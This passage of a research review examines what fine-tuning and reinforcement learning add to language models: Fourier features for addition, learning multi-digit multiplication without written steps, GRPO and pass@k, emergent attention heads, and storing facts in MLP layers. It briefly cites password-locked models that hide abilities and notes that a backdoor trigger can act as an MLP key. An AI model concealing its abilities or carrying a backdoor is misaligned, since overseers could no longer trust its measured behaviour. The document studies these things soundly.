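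Zhou and colleagues use the example 15 + 93 = 108. The last digit of a number can be shown on a dial with ten marks, from 0 to 9. The dial is at 5 for 15 and at 3 for 93. Turning it five marks from 0 and then three more brings it to 8, the last digit of the sum. Positions on this dial repeat every ten numbers, so a network can store them as waves, using a sine and a cosine with period 10. Dials with five marks and with two work the same way. They call these waves Fourier features, after the method of splitting a pattern into waves.

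At the output, each wave raises the scores of the numbers that fit it. In a simplified version with three equally strong waves, a candidate n would get the score

cos(2π(n − 108)/10) + cos(2π(n − 108)/5) + cos(2π(n − 108)/2)

The right answer, 108, scores 3. Its neighbours 107 and 109 score about 0.1, and 113 scores −1. But 98 and 118 also score 3, because they have the same last digit. Long waves, with periods of up to 520, break the tie by adding more to the scores of numbers near 108. They would not be enough on their own, because a wave with a period of 520 is almost flat at its peak, so 109 would score less than 0.01% below 108.

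Zhou and colleagues tested this by filtering waves out of the fine-tuned model, which gets 99.7% of the sums right without any filtering. Long waves here are those with periods above about 10.

| Filtered layers | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The MLP layers mainly estimate the size of the answer, and the attention layers mainly determine its last digit. The errors fit this too. Removing long waves from the MLP layers gave answers that were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100, with the last digit still right. Removing short waves from the attention layers gave answers that were off by less than 6. These removals provide causal evidence about what the parts do, which the comparison of edges does not, but they do not show exactly how the layers combine the two input waves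 into one.

### What came from pretraining

The short waves are already in the number embeddings, the vectors the model starts with. Zhou and colleagues found strong components with periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in GPT-2-XL and similar patterns in other pretrained models. The GPT-2-XL trained from scratch lacked these waves even after ten times as many passes through the data. In that model, the 40th MLP layer alone produced the answer by estimating the size of the sum, with no separate way to determine the last digit.

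Frozen pretrained embeddings alone raised GPT-2-small's accuracy on short addition from under 60% to 100% and made it learn much faster. For this task, the representation of numbers came from pretraining, and it let the model use an exact method instead of an approximate one.

The origin of the procedure's later steps, in the layers above the embeddings, is less clear. GPT-J and Phi-2 showed the same waves when prompted with worked examples, so at least some of the computation existed in those models before fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues do not report the same test on GPT-2-XL before fine-tuning. In GPT-2-small, training built these layers from random weights, but it took 700 passes through the data, compared with 50 for the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL and two to four for Wang's Pythia.

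Fine-tuning probably did rewire Pythia's middle layers somewhat, since giving those layers more capacity improved accuracy in several tasks. But the edge counts overestimate the rewiring by an unknown amount, and neither study shows that fine-tuning built a new arithmetic procedure in a pretrained model. GPT-2-XL fine-tuned on multiplication with products up to 10,000 showed the same kind of waves in its layers, but got only about 75% of the answers right.

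## Multi-digit multiplication without written steps

Long multiplication is a better test than short arithmetic of whether fine-tuning can build new mechanisms. Until recently, language models could rarely multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps, and fine-tuning them on large sets of problems with only the final answers often failed too. That much direct training should bring out a procedure that the base model already has, so if a different kind of training then succeeds, it is more likely to have built a new mechanism.

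### Why the middle digits are hard

In long multiplication, each digit of the answer depends on the digit products that belong to its place and on the carry from the place to its right. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, write this for a product a × b as

sₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ, over all i and j with i + j = k

ĉₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁

cₖ = ĉₖ mod 10

rₖ = ⌊ĉₖ / 10⌋

Places count from the right, so a₀ is the units digit of a and a₁ the tens digit. The answer's digit at place k is cₖ, and rₖ is the carry out of that place. The running quantity ĉₖ contains everything a model needs there, because its last digit is the digit to write and the rest is the carry. For 12 × 34, the calculation goes like this:

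| Place | Digit products | Carry in | Running quantity | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Tens | 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the thousands digit of the answer depends directly on four digit products and, through carries, on six more. In 9,999 × 9,999, the four products plus the incoming carry total 350, so a model has to write 0 and carry 35. If its total is off by one, it writes the wrong digit.

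The first and last digits of a product are easier to find than the middle ones. The last digit takes one single-digit multiplication, and a rough estimate usually gives the first. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024, *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*) use the example 592 × 392 = 232,064. Rounding to 600 × 400 gives 240,000, which has the right first digit but the wrong second one. They think that Llama 2 does something like this. On products of two five-digit numbers, the 13-billion-parameter version had an average confidence of 86% in the correct first digit but only 13% in the correct last digit. Its confidence in the last digit rose to 43% when the prompt included the correct earlier digits, even though the last digit doesn't depend on them. The averages cover only ten problems for each size, but they suggest that the base model could estimate products without an exact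 method for calculating them.

Multiplying a long number by a single digit avoids most of the difficulty. The carry into each place is at most 8, and the digit product one place to the right determines it to within one. Even on these problems, with numbers of up to 40 digits, *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) found that models learned the units digit quickly and the other digits in order, starting from the leading one.

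### Training on the answers alone

The Goat model from the entity-tracking study was an early attempt to teach long arithmetic by fine-tuning, in which Liu and Low (2023) trained Llama-7B on about a million synthetic problems. Writing only the answer, it added two 16-digit numbers with 97.6% accuracy and multiplied a 16-digit number by a single digit with 99.7% accuracy. But when they trained the model specifically to multiply two four-digit numbers without steps, accuracy stayed at zero. For two-digit numbers, accuracy reached about 90% after nearly ten passes through the data. That training set contained every possible two-digit product, so the model could have memorised them.

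Liu and Low therefore taught Goat to write the steps. For 397 × 4,429, it splits 397 into 300 + 90 + 7, writes the three products 1,328,700, 398,610 and 31,003, and adds them one at a time. With these steps, Goat got 96.9% of four-digit products right and 96.7% of five-digit ones. Leaving out the split into 300 + 90 + 7 made little difference, but leaving out the term-by-term addition greatly reduced accuracy. This fits the account above, in which the hard part is adding up many products and carries correctly.

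They called longer products "unlearnable" without written steps, but MathGLM, a model with two billion parameters, soon reached 95% accuracy on four-digit products and 90% on five-digit ones without them. A version with 100 million parameters reached 80% and 56%. MathGLM's training data mixed short and long problems, which may have helped as much as the model's size.

The strongest counterexample is from Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*. They trained a randomly initialized GPT-2-small on 300,000 problems, many of them short. With problems written in the ordinary way, it got 8% of four-digit products right. Padding shorter numbers with zeros to a fixed length alone raised this to 73%, writing the answer from the units digit upwards alone gave 28%, and doing both gave 100%. Another network using the same format was almost perfect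 up to 12 digits and got 84% of 15-digit products right.

Padding puts each digit in the same position in every problem, so what the network learns from easy problems also applies to hard ones. Writing the units digit first lets the network work out the answer in the order that the carries occur. The zero in Liu and Low's test was therefore due to the way they trained the model, and is weak evidence about what a transformer can learn.

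### Removing the written steps gradually

In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) describe stepwise internalization, a method for moving a model from written steps to direct answers. CoT stands for chain of thought, the steps that a model writes before its answer. They first fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2-small to write the steps in full. For 12 × 34, these are the partial products 48 and 360, with their digits in reverse order. Then they deleted the steps from the training examples a few tokens at a time, starting at the beginning, and kept training. By the end, the examples contained only the question and the answer.

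The table gives Deng and colleagues' figures for the percentage of products that each model got entirely right. MathGLM has no scores for the two longest lengths.

| Model and training | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small, answers only | 29 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2-small, writes all steps | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-2-small, steps removed gradually | 100 | 95 | 95 | 99 |
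| MathGLM (2 billion parameters), answers only | 95 | 90 | – | – |

The full chain of steps for a nine-digit product takes 246 tokens, which the final model no longer writes. The training is fragile. Deleting eight tokens per pass through the data worked for seven-digit products, but deleting sixteen did not. Of two runs on nine-digit products that differed only in their random seed, one learned the task and the other failed after the last steps were removed. On 11-digit products, GPT-2-small could not manage with all the steps removed, but its accuracy stayed above 70% with some of them removed.

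Deleting from the end of the chain also worked much worse than deleting from the beginning. Deng and colleagues suspect this is because the model can spread the work of the early steps over all the tokens of the question. The last steps depend on the earlier ones, and there are few tokens between the end of the chain and the answer in which to do them.

The first row matters most for this report's question. GPT-2-small was trained on 808,000 examples of nine-digit multiplication and still got none of the test problems right. If pretraining had left it a working procedure for such products, that much direct training would almost certainly have raised its score above zero. The ability in the third row must then come from fine-tuning, either from the stage where the model learned to write the steps or from the stage where the steps were removed.

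But this argument rests on the model's behaviour. Deng and colleagues did not examine its internals, which they suggest probing in future work. Their results therefore do not show what fine-tuning added or how much it relied on what the model learned in pretraining, such as the representation of numbers that helped GPT-2-small with addition.

### Inside a small network that multiplies

Bai and colleagues examined the inside of a network trained with Deng's method. They chose the smallest network in which the method worked and direct training failed, which had two layers with four attention heads each. They trained it from random weights on 80,800 problems with four-digit numbers, writing all numbers with the units digit first. After 13 passes through the data, the network trained with gradually removed steps got all 1,000 test problems right. An identical network trained only on the answers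 got about 81% of the individual digits right, but all eight digits right on only about 1% of problems. Training for 60 passes did not help, and neither did using a larger network with 12 layers and eight heads per layer.

To see which digits each network used, the researchers changed one digit of the question at random and measured how much the score of each answer digit changed. In the successful network, the middle digits of the answer responded to all the digits they should depend on, while in the other network they responded to only some of them.

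Next they trained linear probes to read the running quantity ĉₖ from the vectors in the second layer, after the attention heads but before the MLP. The probes were much more accurate on the successful network. This fits the results of the digit changes, but it does not prove that the network uses the running quantity.

The attention patterns suggest how the network collects the products. In 8,331 × 5,015 = 41,779,965, the hundreds digit depends on 3 × 5, 3 × 1 and 1 × 0, which add up to 18. A carry of 1 from the tens place brings the running quantity to 19, so the digit is 9. As the network processes the tokens before this digit, each head in the first layer picks out one pair of digits and stores it at the current token. The pair for 3 × 5 is stored at the units digit of 5,015, the pairs for 3 × 1 and 1 × 0 at the hundreds digit, and the pairs that determine the carry at the first digit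 of the answer. When the network has to write the hundreds digit, two heads in the second layer read from these tokens. Bai and colleagues describe this as caching and retrieving partial products, and the links form a small tree for each digit of the answer.

What a head stores is not yet a product. If it gives a share α of its attention to the digit aᵢ and the rest to bⱼ, its output is approximately

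αAᵢ + (1 − α)Bⱼ

where Aᵢ and Bⱼ are the vectors into which the head turns the two digits. Bai and colleagues point out that the set of all such outputs is a Minkowski sum, which consists of every sum of one point from one set and one point from another. Here it gives ten clusters of ten points, and the clusters have the same arrangement as the points inside each of them. Such a sum tells later parts of the network which two digits are involved, but the multiplication still has to happen somewhere, most likely in the MLP layers, and the analysis does not trace that step.

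The network represents digits as waves, similar to the Fourier features used for addition. Waves with periods of 10, 5 and 2, plus a constant, account for about 99% of the variation in the final layer's digit scores. In three dimensions, the ten digits lie at the corners of a prism, with the even digits on one five-sided face and the odd digits on the other. The network trained on answers alone shows no obvious pattern. For addition, GPT-2-XL had these waves only when it was pretrained, but here they developed from random weights, so pretraining is not their only possible source. One reason may be that the network with the waves handles numbers digit by digit, which makes a period of ten useful at every step.

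### Where direct training gets stuck

Bai and colleagues also tracked the loss for each digit of the answer during training. The network trained on answers alone quickly learned the units, the tens and the leading digit, and later the hundreds. It never learned the four digits in between. By then, only those four digits still had errors to correct, but the loss on them stopped falling. Bai and colleagues conclude that training had reached a local optimum, a state in which no small change to the weights helps, although a much better solution exists.

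If the missing piece is the running quantity, then training the network to compute it should solve the problem. They tested this by adding a second term to the usual loss L_LM:

L = L_LM + λ · ½ Σₕ ⅛ Σₖ (zₖʰ − ĉₖ)²

The sums run over two heads h in the second layer and the eight places k of the answer. The number zₖʰ is a linear readout of head h's output at place k, and λ sets the weight of the extra term. The network is still trained without written steps, but the loss increases when the running quantity is hard to read from those heads.

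With this change, the two-layer network got 99% of the products right. It learned the digits at the ends of the answer first, then those nearer the middle. This is stronger evidence than the probes gave that the running quantity matters, because it shows that training for that quantity is enough to get past the obstacle. It also shows that two layers were always sufficient and that answers alone gave the network too little guidance. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the extra term is specific to multiplication. Designing it also requires already knowing a good procedure.

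The resulting network multiplied slightly differently from the one that learned by stepwise removal, even though both had the same design and learned the same task. It formed a similar tree, but one of its heads also attended to all the necessary digits at once.

A change in format can also make multiplication learnable. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained a six-layer network from random weights on a million four-digit problems, with answers but no written steps. With a space between the digits, three runs got 89%, 80% and 78% right. Without the spaces, a single run got 1%. They tentatively suggest that the spaces help because a model predicts each digit from the vector at the previous token. If that token is a digit, its vector would have to represent that digit and also prepare the next one, whereas the vector at a space would be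 free to prepare the next digit.

They went further than Bai and colleagues in testing what the network uses. They took pairs of problems with the same sum of digit products at the thousands place but different incoming carries, 5 and 10, and copied the vector at the space before the thousands digit from one problem into the other. When they did this after the fifth of the six layers, the digit changed to the one implied by the first problem's carry in 84% of cases. This test cannot distinguish whether the vector contains the carry alone or the whole running quantity. For the next place up, the carry first appeared at the space before a neighbouring digit and later moved to its own space. Almost all of the network's remaining errors were off by one, as a slightly wrong carry would produce.

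### What this shows about pretrained models

Bai and colleagues call their direct method "standard fine-tuning", but they started both of their networks from random weights, partly to keep pretrained knowledge from confusing the results. Satariyan's networks were not pretrained either. Deng and colleagues, by contrast, had used a pretrained 12-layer GPT-2. The Bai and Satariyan studies show what a transformer has to build to multiply without written steps, and why training on answers alone may not build it. They do not show that fine-tuning built it in a pretrained model.

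Deng's GPT-2-small may not contain Bai's tree. A network with 12 layers has many more ways to arrange the calculation, and the two-layer networks already differed among themselves. Pretraining may also have supplied part of the solution. GPT-2-small reached 29% on four-digit products when Deng and colleagues trained it on answers alone, compared with about 1% for Bai's 12-layer network. But GPT-2-small also had ten times as many training problems, so pretraining may not explain the difference.

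According to Satariyan and colleagues, other research found that pretrained models do arithmetic with many rules of thumb, each of which applies to a certain range of inputs, and found no component dedicated to carries. This makes it less likely that a base model such as GPT-2-small already contained a procedure for multi-digit multiplication. The team attributes the difference from its own networks to the larger models' training, which never required them to compute carries systematically.

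A feasible experiment would settle the question. Researchers could search for the running quantity in GPT-2-small before any fine-tuning, after the model has learned to write the steps, and after the steps have been removed. At each point, they could copy vectors between matched problems, as Satariyan and colleagues did, to test whether the quantity affects the answer. If it affected the answer only at the last point, fine-tuning would have built the calculation while removing the steps. If it already affected the answer when the model wrote its steps, the later training would mostly have moved or extended the calculation.

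### Current models without written steps

In 2023, Shen and colleagues found that GPT-4, answering directly, had 59% accuracy on products of two three-digit numbers, 5% for four digits and 0% for five. By 2026, several models did well on four digits. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 models ten worked examples and asked them to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing any steps. Qwen3.5-397B got 99.3% right, GPT-5.5 98.5%, Gemini 3 Flash 96.0% and Kimi K2.5 92.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 got 65.7% and GPT-5.2 got 33.2%.

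Baherwani and colleagues stress that these figures are not a ranking. They reached the models through outside providers, whose settings they could not control, and Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% when they ran it themselves. For most models, they made a direct answer more likely by starting the reply with "Answer:". They could not do this for three models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, and selection effects may have distorted those models' scores.

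Even so, the common claim that language models cannot multiply four-digit numbers directly is out of date. The test covered only one length, so it does not show whether the best models have a general procedure or one that fails at five or six digits, as GPT-4's did at four. It also covered only the finished models, not their base versions, so we cannot tell from the scores whether the ability came from pretraining, supervised examples or reinforcement learning.

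## Algorithms and attention heads that appear after reinforcement learning

Supervised training on multiplication shows a model the answers and sometimes the steps, whereas reinforcement learning only rewards the model's own good answers. It is therefore less clear how reinforcement learning could teach a model a calculation that it never performs.

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model answers the same problem several times. How far training raises or lowers the probability of answer i depends on

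Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

where Rᵢ is the answer's reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. If one answer in a group of 16 is right, it gets 3.9 and each of the others gets −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

### What the base model could already sample

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that reward training mostly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already give. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. If a model solves a problem in one attempt with probability p, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

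A model's rank can therefore depend on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a set on any attempt. It solves about 1% of the problems with one attempt each, but about 72% with 128. A trained model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest scores 60% in both cases.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern on every mathematics benchmark they tried, with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models led at small k, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved nearly every problem that its trained version solved. In one run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1%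 to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

A model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer by luck, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, even without worked examples in its prompt.

They also tested whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model:

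perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log P(yₜ))

Here T is the number of tokens, and P(yₜ) is the probability that the model gives to token t after reading the problem and the earlier tokens. On two AIME problems, the base model found the trained model's solutions about as predictable as the most predictable of the base model's own solutions. However, perplexity is an average, so a single token with a one-in-a-million chance would raise the perplexity of a 1,000-token solution by only about 1.4%, even though the base model would almost never write that solution. The test could therefore miss one or two new steps, which may be all that a hard problem needs.

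Distillation, which fine-tunes a model on solutions written by another model, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues take this as evidence that examples can add reasoning patterns that reward training did not. They leave open whether larger-scale reinforcement learning could overtake the base model.

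### How reward makes a rare method common

A model may have a complete method for finding the right answer and still almost never give that answer as its most probable one. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) constructed an example using parity, where the task is to find the product of a list of numbers that are each +1 or −1. They trained small transformers from random weights on a mixture in which a share p of the examples wrote out the running product after each number and the rest gave only the final answer.

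With 50 numbers and p = 0.25, the model learned the long method but not the short one. When it sampled its answers, it used the long method about a quarter of the time and otherwise guessed, so it was right in 25% + 75%/2 = 62.5% of cases. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, it did no better than chance, even after about ten million examples.

The first token explains why. Every long answer starts with the first input number, and so does half of the short answers, because a short answer is equally likely to be +1 or −1. After writing that number, the model should continue with probability

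p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p)

At p = 0.25 the probability of continuing is 0.4, so the most probable choice is to stop. The long method is more probable only when p is above 1/3, and the transformers switched at about that value.

In the simplest kind of reward training, the model trains further on only its own correct answers. All the long answers are correct but only half of the short ones are, so each round raises the share of long answers from p to 2p / (1 + p). One round takes it from 0.25 to 0.4, which is past the threshold. The odds of a long answer double each round, so six rounds are enough from a starting share of 1%. Tsilivis and colleagues proved this for a simplified linear model. In their transformers, greedy accuracy rose from chance to 100% after very little reward training, both with GRPO and with simpler methods.

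They got a similar result with GPT-2 networks, also trained from random weights, that multiplied two five-digit numbers when only 10% or 25% of the training examples included the written steps. Reinforcement learning raised greedy accuracy from nearly zero to 100%, but only if the earlier training had produced some correlation with the right answers. For seven-digit numbers with steps in 10% of the examples, none of three runs learned from the long examples, even after 38 GPU-hours, and reinforcement learning did not fix this. In the parity task, starting reinforcement learning too early sometimes led to longer answers that were still wrong.

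These experiments fit Yue's account, since next-token training had already taught the whole procedure and reward only made the model use it more often. But Tsilivis and colleagues had deliberately put that procedure in the training data. They also fine-tuned the Llama 3.2 3B base model on school mathematics, with written solutions in 5% of the examples, and then trained it with GRPO. The model soon matched a model trained with written solutions in every example and then kept improving, and its solutions no longer resembled the examples. They suspect it was drawing on its pretraining.

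### Problems that the starting model never solved

Other researchers dispute the claim that the base model sets a ceiling. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) cite the ProRL study by Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025), in which prolonged reinforcement learning extended a model's abilities on letter-based picture puzzles that its base model handled poorly. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training with a curriculum can also take a model beyond its base model. Sun and colleagues note that such evidence often comes from large, mixed training sets, which makes it hard to tell what a model learned and why.

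They therefore wrote their own problems, based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game about factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Their version is a small programming language that no model could have seen in pretraining. A "puller" node removes the first colour from the tape and directs the robot according to that colour, and a "painter" node adds a colour to the end. One of the 14 problem families, called HAS, requires a program that accepts a tape only if it contains a certain run of colours, such as blue, red, red, red.

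The starting model, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the HAS problems in 128 attempts each. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only programs passing every test did not improve it, as expected from the GRPO formula when all attempts fail. Rewarding the share of tests passed let the model learn, but progress stopped after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct.

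Training succeeded when Sun and colleagues first rewarded partial success and then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct. Then the rate rose abruptly, and the final model solved nearly every problem in the family.

They call this rise grokking, a term for small networks that fit their training examples and only much later, and suddenly, do well on new ones. Here the success rate jumps on the training problems themselves. A sudden rise does not by itself imply that the model found a new algorithm. Each step had 768 attempts (16 on each of 48 problems), so a success rate of 0.1% gives less than one success per step on average. Each success makes similar programs more likely, so the next success comes sooner. On a chart, this growth looks flat for a long time and then very steep, as the doubling odds in the parity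 task would.

The same pattern appeared with a 14-billion-parameter model and with other problem families, but not reliably. On a family that involved matching more general patterns, the model mastered the problems, but its performance collapsed with further training. In a harder family, the program must put colours at the front of the tape, although painters add them only at the end. The model never fully solved these problems, even when it was rewarded for partial success.

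A curriculum could replace the reward for partial success only if it was closely related to the target. After some basic problems, training on the general patterns led to near-complete mastery of HAS, but training on an equally difficult family that treats the tape as a binary number did not.

Sun and colleagues tested transfer with a separate set of problems, in which the model writes a program that predicts the position of a ball bouncing inside a polygon. They trained the model on six basic kinds of scene, some of which it could already handle occasionally. It then solved 70–85% of new problems of the same difficulty, 50–75% one level up, 15–50% at medium difficulty and less than 10% at the hard level. It could also combine skills it had practised separately, for example solving 60–70% of scenes with both a moving container and gravity, compared with almost none before training. It stayed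 near zero on scenes that need a different kind of reasoning, such as those where the ball follows a periodic path.

### What 128 failures can prove

If a model fails 128 times in a row on a problem, its chance of success per attempt is probably below 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. The same result on 100 problems of similar difficulty lowers that bound to about 0.02%. This is good evidence that ordinary sampling would not have found the answers, and that ordinary reinforcement learning would have had almost nothing to reward. It is the strongest evidence here against the idea that reward training only picks out answers the base model could already find in practice.

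But a zero score is weak evidence that the model lacked the algorithm, as Greenblatt's password-locked models showed. Sun's prompt describes the new language and shows one very simple program, but no solved HAS problem, so it would be worth testing the starting model with a few solved examples in the prompt.

Sun and colleagues print a failed answer that shows how much the starting model already knew. The model had to write a program that finds a blue followed by three reds on a tape. It planned a finite-state machine, a standard device that records how much of the pattern has matched so far. This was the right approach, but the program stopped whenever the next colour did not fit, instead of looking for a new match further along the tape. It also left out the keyword that declares each puller. On the same problem, the trained model used this plan too, but its program returns to the correct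 earlier state after a mismatch and follows the syntax.

In this pair of answers, training seems to have completed and corrected a known method, though a single pair cannot represent the whole family. The reward for partial success also depends on what the model can already do, since it distinguishes between attempts only if some pass more tests than others. This resembles the condition that Tsilivis and colleagues found. Sun and colleagues did not examine the model's internals, so training may have built a new circuit or made better use of old ones.

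### Attention heads that enter the circuit

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, used the EAP-IG method described earlier to find circuits in models trained for mathematical reasoning. They mostly compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, also an instruction-tuned model, with versions of it trained further with distillation, supervised fine-tuning or GRPO. They call an attention head emergent if it is in the trained model's circuit but not in the starting model's.

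In the distilled model, all the MLP layers and about two thirds of the heads from the starting circuit remained, and many new heads joined. Supervised fine-tuning added heads steadily, about half within the first 100 steps, and most stayed until the end. With GRPO, heads entered and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell, and the final set was small.

The learning rate was 40 times higher for supervised fine-tuning than in the main GRPO run, and it may itself affect how much of a circuit survives. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the training method. The difference between the methods was also smaller in Llama-3.2-1B, where GRPO added many heads after step 500.

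Park and colleagues tested whether the heads matter by setting the output of roughly five to ten of them to zero. The table gives the distilled models' accuracy in per cent. "Starting model's heads" are those found only in the starting model's circuit. TriviaQA is a set of general-knowledge questions.

| Model | Heads switched off | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA (science) | AMC (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
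| 1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B | Emergent heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B | Starting model's heads | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 1.5B | TriviaQA heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | Emergent heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B | Starting model's heads | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
| 7B | TriviaQA heads | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

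Each AIME set has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. With the emergent heads switched off, the smaller model solved one fewer problem on the 2024 set and three fewer on the 2025 set. On GPQA and AMC, switching them off hurt its scores less than switching off the starting model's heads. The larger model solved four more problems on the 2024 set with the emergent heads switched off, and switching off the other groups of heads helped about as much. These results do not show that the emergent heads have a special role in reasoning.

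Switching off about ten of the heads that emerged in supervised fine-tuning had a much larger effect, often lowering scores to near zero. But switching off the TriviaQA heads also collapsed the smaller distilled model's scores, so a collapse may only mean that the model needs those heads for everything. Setting a head to zero is also harsh because it removes even the part of its output that is the same for every prompt. In a small trial, Park and colleagues instead replaced head outputs with their averages. Doing this to five emergent heads lowered AMC accuracy from about 60% to about 50%, as did doing it to five of the starting model's heads.

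A head's absence from the starting circuit also doesn't establish that the head is new, because Park and colleagues traced each model's circuit on the opening of its own answer. The starting model's text began with phrases like "We'll use Python to help us", and the trained model's with phrases like "Okay, so I have this problem". The circuits may differ because the texts differ, or because of the cutoff on edges, as in Wang's study.

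Their results for Qwen3-8B show how much the prompt alone can change a circuit. A setting in the prompt turns the model's written reasoning phase on or off. The circuit had many more heads with the phase off than with it on, although the weights were identical.

Emergent heads can have functions before reinforcement learning begins. The clearest sign is that halving their output in the starting model changes its accuracy. Park and colleagues did this with the heads that emerged after 100 steps of GRPO on GSM8K. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 13.3% to 3.3%, a difference of only three problems, but accuracy on another mathematics set of 500 problems rose from 56% to 63%. So these heads already influenced the starting model's answers, even though its circuit did not include them.

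Park and colleagues conclude that GRPO mainly improves the use of existing knowledge and pathways, in line with Yue's argument, and that distillation and supervised fine-tuning add new ones. Testing the second conclusion requires checking what the heads compute. Researchers could run the starting and trained models on the same solution, compare what each head reads and writes, and then replace the emergent heads' weights in the trained model with the starting model's weights, as Gupta and colleagues did for caving.

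## New facts stored in MLP layers

When a fine-tuned model correctly names an actor in a film that a researcher made up, the information must have come from fine-tuning. An ability to multiply is harder to attribute, because the base model may already contain a hidden method that a better prompt might bring out. The open questions are where training stores the invented facts and whether the model retrieves them with mechanisms from pretraining.

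### Keys and values

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, treat an MLP layer as a store of key–value pairs and write it as

MLP(x) = W_proj σ(W_fc x)

where x is the vector at one token. The matrix W_fc and the simple non-linear function σ turn x into a longer vector, the key. The matrix W_proj turns the key into the value, which the layer adds to the residual stream. In the France example, the key is the pattern that "France" produces at the final token, and the value is a vector that makes "Paris" more probable. To store another fact, training has to make W_proj map one more key to the right value.

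Call this matrix W. The smallest change that makes it send a key k to a new value v is

ΔW = (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Here v − Wk is the difference between the desired value and the current one. The factor kᵀ makes the correction depend only on an input's component along k. Dividing by kᵀk, the squared length of k, scales the correction so that the updated matrix maps k exactly to v.

A two-dimensional example shows the side effects. Let W be the identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged, and let k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 2). Then Wk is (1, 0), v − Wk is (−1, 2), and kᵀk is 1. So ΔW has the rows (−1, 0) and (2, 0), and the new matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (2, 1).

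| Input | Output before the update | Output after the update |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the new key | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 2) |

The key (0, 1) is at right angles to the new key, so the update doesn't change its value. The key (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with the new key by 0.6, so 0.6 of the correction is added to its value: (0.6, 0.8) + 0.6 × (−1, 2) = (0, 2). The matrix now returns the same value for this key as for the new key, and the old fact is lost. This side effect is called interference.

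Hu and colleagues show that interference builds up with every new fact, because the total shift in an old fact's value is the sum of all later corrections, each multiplied by the overlap between its key and the old fact's key. They studied ROME and MEMIT, two methods that write facts directly into the MLP weights without training. Both methods reduce the damage by first adjusting the new key so that the change avoids directions that the model's existing keys use heavily. Even so, a model becomes unusable after dozens or hundreds of successive edits. Hu and colleagues found overlapping keys in every layer of every model they examined, though the keys overlapped less in larger models.

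Fine-tuning steps have a form similar to this formula, because the gradient for W_proj on a single token is also a column vector multiplied by kᵀ. Such an update adds one direction to the matrix, which is why singular vectors can reveal it. A backdoor can use the same form, with its trigger as the key. Fine-tuning takes thousands of steps and also changes W_fc, the attention heads and every other layer, so the formula describes only the simplest way to store a fact.

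### How many facts a layer can hold

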